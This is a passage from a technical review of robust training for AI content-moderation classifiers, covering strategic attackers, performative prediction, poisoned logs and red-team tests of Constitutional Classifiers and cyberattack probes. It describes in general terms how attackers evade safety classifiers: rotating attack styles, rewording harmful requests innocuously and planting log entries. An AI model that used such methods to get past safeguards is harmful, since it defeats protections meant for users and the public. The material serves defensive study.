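| Alignment after that labelling (Markov and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | Average AUPRC up .015 |
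| Labelling extra comments (Sagawa and colleagues) | 1.55 million | 12,900 hours | Worst-group accuracy up 2.8 points |
| Retraining correction probes after an alarm (Sandoval and Topcu) | 600 | 5 hours | Median recall up 1.4 points |
| Monitoring scores (Leong) | 0 | 0 | Alarm within about 40 prompts of an abrupt shift |
| Restricted worst-case training | 0 | 0 | No moderation result |

The OpenAI rows allow the fairest comparison. Starting from public and synthetic examples, alignment achieved about three-tenths of the gain from 60,000 production labels, with no labelling. Alignment is a good stopgap for a new product, but once labels for current traffic exist, further labelling looks like the better choice, particularly if the current model helps to choose the items. The CivilComments result suggests that simply labelling more items can be a poor use of labellers' time.

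Monitoring takes few resources, but an alarm doesn't improve the classifier until someone labels the new traffic, and rare harms can grow a lot without triggering one. Labelling a small random sample every week would partly address this, although it would measure common categories much more accurately than rare ones.

Restricted worst-case training needs no new labels for the training step, and a team that already stores a log would mainly need engineering and computing time. The team would still need some recent labels to choose the radius and to check that the log covers later inputs. Those labels could be used for ordinary training instead, so the method has to outperform that. On the UCI datasets, the method's gains came with at most 150 labelled examples, far fewer than most moderation teams have.

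The restricted method is therefore most plausibly useful where alignment did well, when labels come from one source and traffic from another. A direct test would fit ordinary logistic regression, an aligned classifier and the restricted method to the same public labels and the same log, then compare their recall at a fixed false positive rate on a random sample of the following month's traffic. Repeating the test with 600 recent labels added for each would show whether any advantage remains. Sexual content would be a sensible first category, since at OpenAI's 2022 rates 10,000 random items would include about 150 positives, compared with nine for self-harm.

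## When inputs respond to the classifier: who moves last

In the tests of ordinary shift, the traffic would have been the same whatever classifier the researchers had trained. People who want to get harmful content through don't behave like that. Write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of traffic that arrives when the deployed classifier has parameters $\theta$. Traffic can depend on the classifier in several ways:

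- **Fixed shift.** $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. For example, users start pasting in codebases because the product has a new feature.
- **Strategic response.** People know roughly what the classifier blocks, and they change their input if getting it through is worth more to them than the change costs.
- **Repeated attack.** An attacker who doesn't know the classifier submits a request, sees whether it gets through, and tries again. Traffic then also depends on what attackers learned from earlier classifiers.

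### The argument that training already covers attackers

The best case for using worst-case training against attackers has three premises:

1. The maximiser chooses its distribution after seeing the classifier.
2. The worst-case loss therefore covers every response inside the ambiguity set.
3. Attackers' responses lie inside the set.

If all three are true, training covers attackers.

The first premise holds because training solves the inner maximisation afresh for each $\theta$. The second is the usual guarantee under containment, applied to $D(\theta)$. It holds whether attackers found their response by reading the classifier's weights or by trial and error. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who respond to their own estimate of an undisclosed classifier, and the guarantee covers them too. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*,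 prove a version in which the set varies with the classifier, provided it contains the true response.

The order of moves matters less than which moves the ambiguity set permits. For logistic regression with support restricted to a finite set, the minimax theorem gives the same worst-case loss whether the maximiser or the engineer moves second.

So the argument depends on the third premise, and an attacker's ignorance doesn't make that premise any safer to assume. In the two-point example, the classifier flags prompts above 1 and harmful prompts start out at 2. An attacker who knows the threshold moves a prompt by 1, while one who wrongly believes the threshold is at 0 moves it by 2. The second attacker wastes effort but sends traffic further from the training data.

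### The maximiser's price and the attacker's cost

Strategic classification models the response directly. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which one player, the Jury, publishes a classifier and the other, the Contestant, then changes inputs to get them accepted. The Contestant's payoff is 1 for an accepted input and −1 for a rejected one, minus the cost of the change. Set beside the inner maximum of the Wasserstein dual, the two choices look almost the same:

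$$\text{maximiser: }\ \max_u\big[\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)\big],\qquad \text{Contestant: }\ \max_{x'}\big[f(x')-c(x,x')\big].$$

Each moves an item when the gain exceeds the cost of the move times a multiplier. The Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and its multiplier is 1, so it moves a rejected input if it can reach some accepted input at a cost below 2.

| | Maximiser | Contestant |
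|---|---|---|
| Gain from a move | Rise in the classifier's loss | 2, for getting a rejected input accepted |
| Price per unit of cost | $\lambda$, which depends on the radius | 1 |
| Source of the cost function | The designer chooses it | The people who change their inputs bear it |
| Items that may move | Any, including harmless ones | Rejected ones |
| Where a move ends | Wherever loss minus price times cost is highest | The cheapest accepted input |

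The difference in the last row matters for moderation. At a radius of 0.2, the maximiser in the two-point example raised the loss most by moving a tiny share of prompts extremely far. An attacker gains nothing by moving a prompt further once it has crossed the threshold. With the same budget, the attacker could move 20% of all probability, or 40% of the harmful prompts, from 2 to just below 1. The bound on log loss still covers this attack, but it is loose, because a worst-case loss of 0.527 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 76%.

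Some researchers therefore replace the log loss. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies the largest error rate over the ball, which is 20% here. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) train on the distance each example would have to move before the classifier got it wrong, concentrating on the examples with the shortest distances. This objective is closer to what attackers do, but it is no longer convex. Standard descent methods still appeared to reach the best solution in their experiments.

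### Who knows the cost

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, both players know the cost function. If a moderation engineer knew it too, the third premise would follow. Suppose the transport cost is the attackers' true cost, and $m$ is the share of traffic whose senders would change their input. No sender would make a change costing 2 or more for a gain of 2, so the resulting traffic lies within a Wasserstein distance of $2m$ of the original, whatever the classifier. With $m=0.04\%$, a radius of 0.0008 plus an allowance for sampling error is enough.

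The cost function in Wasserstein training measures distance between embeddings rather than an attacker's effort. An attacker can translate a prompt in seconds, yet the translation's embedding may be far from the original's. If so little effort can move a prompt that far, a limit on attackers' effort doesn't limit how far their prompts move in embedding space.

Even when the form of the attackers' cost function is known, a small error in its scale can let harmful prompts through. Suppose an engineer estimates the cost in the two-point example at 1.5 per unit of distance and lowers the threshold to 0.5. Moving a harmful prompt from 2 to 0.5 would then cost 2.25, so no attacker should try. If the true cost is 1.3 per unit, the move costs 1.95 and every harmful prompt gets through. A lower threshold would leave more margin for error but also flag more harmless prompts.

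Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that this fragility is general. They consider costs based on a norm that weights directions differently. For any two different weightings, there is a distribution on which each cost has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under the assumed cost does no better than chance under the real one. They construct that distribution as a worst case, so the error should be smaller on typical data. They propose training for the worst cost in a set of plausible ones, and the guarantee holds even if the cost changes over time, as long as it stays in that set.

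The classifier may also affect the cost of manipulation. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that lax oversight makes later manipulation less costly, and models a firm that is unsure how strong this effect will be.

Rough knowledge of a spammer's costs can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function meant to reflect the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message, for instance by removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost function was substantially wrong and spammers did only a little gaming. This result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated gaming.

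For general distance-based costs, Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best classifier in the strategic problem is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding just a local optimum is also hard. Robust logistic regression, by contrast, is convex because its ambiguity set does not change with the classifier, which also means that it does not model how inputs respond.

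### Who reacts faster

The Contestant responds once, to a fixed classifier. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides learn over time and shows that the slower side effectively moves first. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can adapt to it and move last. If the filter's owner retrains it every few hours and spammers adapt weekly, spammers have to plan for the filter the owner will train in response to them.

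Most moderation looks like the first case. An attacker can try a dozen wordings in an hour, while retraining takes days or weeks, so putting the maximiser second matches the real order of moves between retrainings. Zrnic and colleagues also find a logistic regression setting in which both sides prefer the reverse order, with people moving first and the classifier following. Reversing the order in moderation would require fresh labels within hours. People can also exploit a system that reacts quickly. For example, groups of ride-sharing drivers have logged off together to trigger surge pricing, then returned once fares had risen.

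### Traffic that depends on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general framework for models that change their own data. They judge a classifier by its performative risk, the expected loss on the traffic that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

An optimal classifier has the lowest performative risk. A classifier is stable if, on the traffic it brings about, no other classifier has lower loss, so retraining on that traffic returns the same classifier. Neither property implies the other.

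Their coin example shows the gap between stable and optimal models. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta X$. With numbers chosen for illustration, the true probability is $\frac12+0.2X+0.1\theta X$, so predictions slightly influence outcomes. Without that influence, the best $\theta$ would be 0.2. The stable value is 0.222, where the prediction matches the probability it produces. The optimal value is 0.25, because bolder predictions also make the coin more predictable. The difference in loss is tiny here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal.

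Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and traffic doesn't react too strongly. They measure the reaction in Wasserstein distance, requiring

$$W\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le s\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for a small enough $s$. This condition would also rescue the third premise. Centre the ball on traffic under the current classifier, and a radius of $s\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert$ contains the response to its replacement $\theta'$. However, it fails when people react to a threshold. If a tiny change in the weights pushes a popular style of attack from just under the threshold to just over it, attackers may all switch at once, and no finite $s$ describes that.

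Robust versions of the framework differ in their target solution. Xue and Sun look for the optimum, using a Kullback–Leibler set around an assumed response, so they protect only against reweightings of the inputs that response produces. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, look for a stable point. In each round they build the ambiguity set from the data that the previous decision produced, then minimise the worst-case loss over it. A robust stable point is a decision that this procedure leaves unchanged. A robust optimum would also account for how the set moves when the decision changes, which the engineer can't observe before deployment.

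Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, also seek a stable point, using a Wasserstein penalty whose strength may depend on the model. They tested it on credit data with simulated applicants who shift three features in proportion to the classifier's weights. When applicants didn't react, ordinary training was more accurate after deployment. When they did, the Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler versions were both consistently more accurate. When the reaction was strong, the Wasserstein version settled within 10 rounds. But these applicants respond smoothly, within the limits the theory allows, and never switch from one approach to another.

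### Retraining every month against two styles

Suppose each prompt now has two coordinates, for how strongly it uses style A and style B. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0), harmful prompts in style A at (2, 0) and harmful prompts in style B at (0, 2). As before, half the probability is on harmful prompts. Each month the team labels a sample of the previous month's traffic and retrains logistic regression. The ambiguity set has a radius of 0.2, has its support restricted to that previous month's log, and allows no label changes.

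If last month's attackers used style A, the training data are a version of the two-point example. With the midpoint fixed halfway between the classes, the best classifier scores harmful prompts in style A at 0.9 and harmless prompts at 0.1, and its worst-case loss is 0.325. Nothing in the data uses style B, so even a slight weight penalty sets the weight on the style B coordinate to zero. Harmful prompts in style B then score 0.1, the same as harmless ones.

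The attackers switch to style B and all of their prompts get through. The average loss is 1.204, nearly four times the supposed bound. A month later the log holds style B, the team retrains, and the attackers go back to style A:

| Month | Harmful style in last month's data | Style attackers now use | Caught, using last month's data | Caught, using all past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0% | 0% |
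| 2 | B | A | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | A | B | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | B | A | 0% | 100% |

The team using only last month's data always trains against the style attackers have just abandoned. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A classifier that flags both styles would be optimal, but it isn't stable under this routine. If attackers kept using style A, the next retraining would drop the weight on style B. If they stopped altogether, last month's data would contain no harmful content, and nothing in it would train the next classifier to flag anything.

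A larger radius doesn't help. Moving all the harmful prompts from one style to the other takes a Wasserstein distance of 1.41, but the restricted classifier already scores everything 0.5 at a radius of 1. The new style is also missing from the log, so support restriction and a fixed input marginal both exclude it.

### Keeping the old data

A team that keeps all its labelled data and logs has examples of both styles from the second month on. The best classifier then scores both at 0.9, and the average loss is 0.105 whichever style attackers use. A month with only one style is still 0.71 from the pooled training data, outside the radius of 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. The team could raise the radius to 0.71 to get a valid guarantee, and the classifier would still score both styles at 0.65.

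Keeping the old log without the old labels would not be enough. Suppose the labels show only style A, while the log contains both styles. The maximiser may put harmful probability on style B, but moving it to (0, 0) uses less of the budget for the same gain. Every score for style B between 0.1 and 0.9 then gives the same worst-case loss of 0.325, so minimising that loss need not lead the classifier to flag style B.

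Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain more generally why keeping past data helps in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. In an example nearly identical to the 1, 0, 1, 0 one, they show that retraining on all past data settles towards one half, which is also the optimum. Their main theorem uses regret, the total loss beyond that of the best single model in hindsight. If average regret shrinks to zero, then choosing at random among the models deployed so far is stable in the long run, however traffic responds. In the two-style example, the team that uses only last month's data has an extra loss of 1.10 every month compared with a classifier that flags both styles. The team that keeps all its data has that extra loss only once, which averages 0.09 per month over a year.

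Choosing at random among models works less well against people who can retry. If the system picks at random between a detector for style A and a detector for style B, a harmful prompt in either style gets through half the time. An attacker who submits it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The theorem concerns average loss with one draw of the model per example, which can look acceptable even when nearly every persistent attacker succeeds.

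How much history a team needs depends on how many styles attackers rotate through. Two months of data cover a rotation of two styles but always miss one style in a rotation of three. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, compared windows in a credit-scoring simulation. Training on the last two rounds instead of one nearly halved the early change in loss caused by the population's response. Longer windows reduced it further, but by less each time, while memory use and computing time per round grew in proportion to the window. The simulated applicants didn't rotate between strategies, so long windows may help more against attackers who do.

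A sensible compromise for moderation is to let ordinary traffic expire but keep every labelled harmful example, reweighted to current prevalence. Harmful examples are rare, so storing them takes little space, although privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep them. Attackers then have to find a style that the team has never labelled instead of returning to an old one.

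## Assumptions about the shift that attackers break

The restricted method depends on five assumptions about how traffic changes. Each is reasonable when the changes are unrelated to the classifier. But attackers look for inputs on which the classifier fails, and those inputs tend to violate one of the assumptions.

### Future inputs resemble logged ones

Under ordinary shift, an input type that is missing from a large log is usually rare, so errors on it add little to the average loss. Attackers break this assumption because they choose what to send. A type of prompt that arrives ten times a day would probably be missing from a log of 100,000 prompts, but it can become common within hours of someone discovering that it evades the classifier.

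The new inputs need not be close to old ones either. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of spammers who post explicit images. The spammers altered their images conspicuously, whereas most research on adversarial examples assumes tiny changes. The study suggested that they probably used a fixed set of techniques, so defenders may be able to list them.

A team can add such cases to the candidate set before any user sends them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generates examples on a large scale. The researchers write a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model without safety training then produces requests and answers for each kind. Further steps translate and reword these examples, and another model generates attacks in known styles. A model guarded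 by the resulting classifiers blocked over 95% of automated attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without them.

Unlike logged examples, synthetic ones come with labels. In the two-point example, the classifier's bound of 0.311 did not cover harmful prompts at −1. Adding one red-team prompt at −1, labelled harmful, raises the bound to 0.386 and covers them. Because that prompt is labelled, the maximiser cannot treat it as benign, as it could if the prompt were only logged.

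The main drawback of synthetic data is that the team has to think of the attack first. Synthetic data can also differ from real use. Sharma and colleagues took their harmless examples from contractors instead of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues list training data that better represents production traffic as a possible improvement. Logs therefore complement synthetic data by adding ordinary variety to its examples of attacks that have not happened yet.

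### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

The other option is to let the classifier decline to decide. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can work even when an attacker knows the classifier and chooses every incoming input, provided that the system sees a batch of those inputs, without labels, before it decides which to reject. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
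2. Search for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on as many incoming inputs as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees on more than a small share of the batch.

The labelled data don't show which of the two classifiers is right about a rejected input. In the example with two styles of attack, suppose that all the labelled attacks are in style A but attackers have switched to style B. A linear classifier that flags both styles agrees with the old one on every labelled example and disagrees on every prompt in style B. The algorithm therefore rejects all of those prompts, which would otherwise have passed.

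With $n$ labelled examples and $n$ incoming inputs, the guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of incoming inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies is at most

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

The share of ordinary inputs that it rejects has the same limit. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For linear classifiers, it is the number of coordinates plus one. With 100,000 labelled examples and embeddings of 1,000 coordinates, $e$ is about 0.59, which is nearly useless. With 8 coordinates, $e$ is about 0.056. This is still 140 times the share of self-harm prompts in OpenAI's traffic, so the system could miss all of them without violating the guarantee.

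The share of shifted traffic that the system rejects has no comparable limit. Goldwasser and colleagues bound it only by the rejection rate on old traffic plus the total variation distance, which is the share of probability on which the old and new distributions differ. In the two-style example, that distance is 0.5 and the system rejects half of all traffic. It would reject just as much if the unfamiliar prompts came from harmless users of a new product.

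The theory also requires that the policy stay the same and that some classifier of the chosen type make no errors. If the best available classifier has an error rate of 1% on both old and new data, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate on new traffic and the rejection rate on old traffic are both below about 3.5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies of it to the test set, as a spammer might. An existing method that sets its rejection rule without using the test inputs failed on these copies. The simplified algorithm, which trained a second model to distinguish test images from training images, rejected most of the copies and few ordinary letters.

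The copies were detectable because there were thousands of them. An attacker who needs only one request to get through leaves no such cluster, and a system that must answer immediately cannot wait to collect a batch of requests. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector daily and inspecting what it rejects, which would limit a long campaign but not prevent its first successes.

Abstaining can mean sending an item to a more capable classifier instead of refusing it. Cunningham and colleagues' final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage. The operator has to pay for the second stage's capacity, and a burst of unfamiliar but harmless traffic could exceed it.

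### Traffic moves only a short distance on average

Under ordinary shift, most users write much as they did last month, so inputs move only a short distance in embedding space on average. A team can estimate much of this movement by comparing old inputs with new ones. Attackers are limited by time, queries and banned accounts rather than by embedding distance, so they have no reason to keep their movements short.

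Giving harmful items their own Wasserstein ball helps only while most of their senders don't adapt. If the attackers who adapt send at most 14% of harmful traffic, a radius of 0.2 covers them even when they move their prompts by 1.41, the distance between unrelated directions in embedding space. If every sender adapts this way, the radius has to be 1.41, which will often be larger than the distance between the harmful and harmless classes.

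A designer can make the transport cost resemble an attacker's effort more closely by charging nothing for changes that are easy to make, such as translation. Let $T$ range over a list of such changes, including no change at all. In the dual for the plain ball, the term for each training example then satisfies

$$\max_u\big[\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)\big]\ \ge\ \max_T\,\ell\big(T(z_i)\big),$$

whatever the price $\lambda$. Training guards against the worst listed version of every example without using any of the radius. With support restriction, the team must also add the changed versions to the candidate set.

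Sharma and colleagues used a milder form of this idea, adding transformed examples to the training data instead of searching for the worst version of each example. Robustness generally improved as they added more kinds of transformation. But covering combinations takes a lot of computing, since 20 kinds of transformation already give 400 ways to apply one or two different ones in order. The method also assumes that transforming an example doesn't change its correct label, but rewording can change it.

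Red-team tests measure attackers' effort in more useful units, such as attempts and hours. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against Cunningham and colleagues' final system in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours to discover. If an operator flagged every failed attempt and closed each account after 20 flags, that many attempts would use up nearly 10,000 accounts. This figure is only an illustration, since an attacker who expected bans would send fewer requests and choose them more carefully.

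Harmless users can also be banned, because false positives are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a typical user would have to send about 40,000 prompts to collect 20 flags, but a chemistry teacher might collect them sooner and lose the account. An operator would need a person to review accounts before closing them, at least in such fields.

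### Nearby inputs share a label

If labels changed at random between neighbouring texts, no classifier could work on new inputs. In ordinary traffic, most small changes to a text leave its label the same, apart from hard cases such as one-word reversals. Attackers look for these exceptions because a harmful request is most likely to get past the classifier when it resembles something benign.

Kramár and colleagues point out, for example, that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common defensive work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts but 6.7% of short, harmless security prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt flagged 0.3% and 14.1% respectively, so general language ability does not remove the overlap.

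In Anthropic's 2025 red-team test, rewording a harmful question in innocuous terms was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many of the answers were much less useful than their scores indicated, partly because making a question harmless often makes the answer harmless too.

Restricting the support to logged traffic partly accounts for harmful content in benign surroundings, because the candidate set includes each logged input twice, once labelled harmful and once labelled benign. But the classifier can respond only by raising the scores of all nearby inputs, including prompts that really are benign.

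When harm is rare, this leads to many false alarms. Suppose 400 of a million prompts are harmful, and attackers have hidden 40 of these in a region that also holds 10,000 benign prompts. If the classifier cannot tell the harmful prompts from the benign ones there, it can catch the 40 only by flagging the whole region, which produces 250 false alarms for each harmful prompt. An operator may accept that rate to catch requests for help with biological weapons, but probably not to catch insults.

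Seeing the model's answers can help a classifier separate requests that look alike, since nearly identical requests may produce different answers. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding classifiers on a sample of prompts from their red-team test. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

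Combining classifiers that rely on different representations also helps. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of a probe on the guarded model's activations (weight 0.55) and a separately trained language model (weight 0.45). On red-team data, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the language model's than two language models' scores did with each other, and the combination of probe and language model missed fewer attacks than either alone.

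The same idea could improve a transport cost. If the cost is the sum of distances in two representations, a harmful text is close to a benign one only if it is close in both. No one appears to have tested this for moderation, and training would need both representations for every logged input.

### The log is clean

Without attackers, a log contains some corrupted files and accidental pastes, which a team can tolerate or delete. But anyone who uses the product can also write to its log, and support restriction can give a single entry great weight.

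In the earlier two-point example, the logged inputs are at 0.2 and 1.6 and the radius is 0.2. Adding a third logged input at −1 raises the original classifier's worst case from 0.311 to 0.386, because the maximiser can now put harmful probability there. If that input is a real attack, accounting for it is useful protection. A planted input at 3 has exactly the same effect on the worst case, but because the maximiser labels it benign even though it lies well inside the harmful region.

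The difference appears when the team retrains and lets the threshold move as well as the slope:

| Logged inputs | Worst-case loss after retraining | Threshold | Harmful prompt at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1.6 | 0.295 | 0.95 | Caught |
| 0.2, 1.6 and −1 | 0.370 | 0.72 | Caught |
| 0.2, 1.6 and 3 | 0.370 | 1.27 | Missed |

One planted message is enough to create a gap, and the worst-case loss does not distinguish that message from a real attack. For the original classifier, the maximiser assigns the planted message 6.7% of the probability, about 6,700 times its actual share in a log of 100,000 messages.

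Matching the input marginal removes this leverage, as it did for the corrupted file at −50. An attacker would then have to supply a substantial part of the log to have a noticeable effect, and supplying that much is easier to detect and to limit per account. But a real attack that appears once among $N$ logged inputs also has a weight of only $1/N$, so the classifier learns almost nothing from it.

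One compromise is to cap the weight of each logged input at, say, 100 times its actual share. With this cap, the planted input raises the original classifier's worst case only from 0.311 to 0.312 if almost all the other logged inputs are at 0.2 and 1.6. The cap weakens protection against rare attacks by the same amount, so a team should exempt inputs that a reviewer has confirmed are harmful.

### Poisoned unlabelled data

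Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of an image classifier's unlabelled training data could make it assign any label they wanted to a chosen test image. Comparable attacks through labelled data needed control of about 1%. To control 0.1% of a log of 100,000 messages, an attacker would need to send 100 of them.

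The attacked methods train on their own predicted labels, so one wrong prediction can lead to others. Restricted worst-case training does not predict labels, so this attack does not apply directly. The broader problem still applies, because people use unlabelled data to avoid having to review it. Carlini also found that the more accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison, which suggests that better learning from unlabelled data will not solve the problem.

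Carlini's best defence records how the model's prediction for each unlabelled image changes during training. The predictions for planted images mostly influence one another, while the prediction for an ordinary image depends on many other images. In tests, the defence separated the two groups perfectly, and retraining without the planted images stopped the attack. The defence doubles training time, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it.

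The method could be hard to apply to chat logs, because the ordinary images it came closest to removing were near-duplicates of each other. Near-duplicates in chat traffic include greetings, which a team can lose without harm, but also copies of a popular attack, which it needs to keep.

### Logs that the current classifier has filtered

The classifier itself can distort the log. If a system stores only the requests it answered, the log lacks everything the classifier blocked. In the two-point example, a classifier that blocks prompts above 1 would leave only the inputs at 0.2 in the log.

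Matching the input marginal of this filtered log would make the classifier useless. All of the harmful probability would have to move from 2 to 0.2, which would raise the smallest workable radius from 0.3 to 1. At that radius, the only distribution in the set has every input at 0.2 and half of them harmful, so the best classifier scores everything 0.5. The whole shift comes from the filter, not from any change in what users send.

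Filtering is also hard to spot with support restriction, because the optimization problem still has a solution. The candidate set keeps the labelled harmful examples but leaves out new variants that the current classifier already blocks, so a retrained classifier might stop blocking those variants.

The remedy is to log requests before the classifier acts and to record its decision with each one. This requires storing harmful content securely, and logging cannot recover answers that the model never generated. A shadow deployment, in which a new classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything, at least prevents the new classifier from filtering its own data. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month. If an older classifier is still blocking requests, it still affects the log.

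### Training that allows for outliers

Wasserstein training is sensitive to bad data at the centre of the ball too. Moving even a small share of probability to a distant outlier costs a lot, so a few corrupted labelled examples can put the true distribution far outside the radius. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, address this by allowing an arbitrary share $\alpha$ of the data to be wrong. They replace the usual distance with

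$$W^{\alpha}(Q,\hat P)=\min_{P'}\big\{W(Q,P'):\ \mathrm{TV}(P',\hat P)\le\alpha\big\},$$

where TV is total variation distance. In effect, this ignores the share $\alpha$ of probability that costs most to move. The ambiguity set contains distributions within the radius by this measure, as long as their variance is also limited. Without that limit, the maximiser could place the ignored share infinitely far away.

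If no direction in the data has variance above 1, the trained model's loss on clean data exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

$$L\,\big(\varepsilon+\sqrt{d\,\alpha}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the radius, $d$ the number of dimensions and $L$ the greatest rate at which the best model's loss changes with distance. With 1,000 dimensions and 0.1% corruption, the square root is 1. If the loss depends on only $k$ directions, a refined version of the method replaces $d$ by $k$, and for two directions the square root falls to about 0.045.

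Nietert and colleagues tested the method mainly on small simulated regression problems with 10% of the data corrupted. Its error stayed low when the assumed share of corruption was at least the true share, while standard Wasserstein training did much worse. The method remains a convex program for suitable losses. However, the designer needs a reasonable estimate of how much data is corrupt.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) argues that this formulation is better suited to outliers in future data than to outliers in training data. As the radius shrinks to zero, the objective approaches an average over the training examples with the highest losses. Corrupted examples often have high losses, so training may give them more weight instead of less.

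Their alternative treats the two problems separately. The learner first assumes that an attacker has replaced a share $\alpha$ of the training examples, then guards against a Wasserstein shift from the clean distribution. For logistic regression, if the shift can't change labels, guarding against it amounts to the familiar weight penalty. To handle the replaced examples, the algorithm uses averages that resist outliers instead of ordinary averages over examples at each weight update.

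The resulting error is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of corrupted examples, regardless of the number of dimensions $d$. The number of labelled examples required grows roughly as $d/\alpha$, which is on the order of a million for 1,000 dimensions and 0.1% corruption.

Neither method protects a log that is used as the support. Both allow for corrupted examples at the centre of the ball, but a planted log entry is a point the maximiser can move probability to. Combining Nietert and colleagues' distance with support restriction would make the planted input at 3 more damaging. With $\alpha=1\%$, the maximiser could move 1% of all probability there without adding to the distance, and the original classifier's worst case would rise from 0.386 to 0.425. Li and colleagues' algorithm relies on the weight penalty, which support restriction does not have.

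Both also face a difficulty because harmful content is rare. When 0.04% of examples are harmful, an allowance of 0.1% for corrupted data is more than twice the size of the harmful class, so a method that discards outliers could discard every harmful example. A team would have to set the allowance separately for each class.

### Average loss is what matters

For spam or everyday harassment, total damage grows roughly with the number of items that get through, so it makes sense to minimize average loss. But an attacker may need only one success. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it at will, so a low error rate on past traffic is weak evidence of a low error rate in the future.

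Kramár and colleagues tested this for probes on cyberattack requests. A language model rewrote each harmful request to make it harder to detect, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The table compares misses on the original kind of request with misses on rewritten ones:

| Classifier | Ordinary attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 47.6% |
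| Selected probe, using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 35.5% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detection prompt | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 42.5% chance of success on each would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The test may understate the threat because each rewrite was a single attempt. An earlier version that used feedback from failures did not do significantly better, but determined people might do so.

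The miss rates are high partly because the team chose thresholds that would give very few false alarms. One variant missed only 3.9% of rewritten attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging, though they measure something different. Sharma and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

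That prototype also refused about 44% of production traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version focused on chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. However, the 3,000-plus hours of human testing did not cover this version, which was tested with automated attacks instead.

The 2026 successor achieved much lower costs with people still attacking it. Cunningham and colleagues count a bypass as serious if it answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Computing costs in the table are relative to the oldest of the four systems:

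| System | Serious bypasses | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
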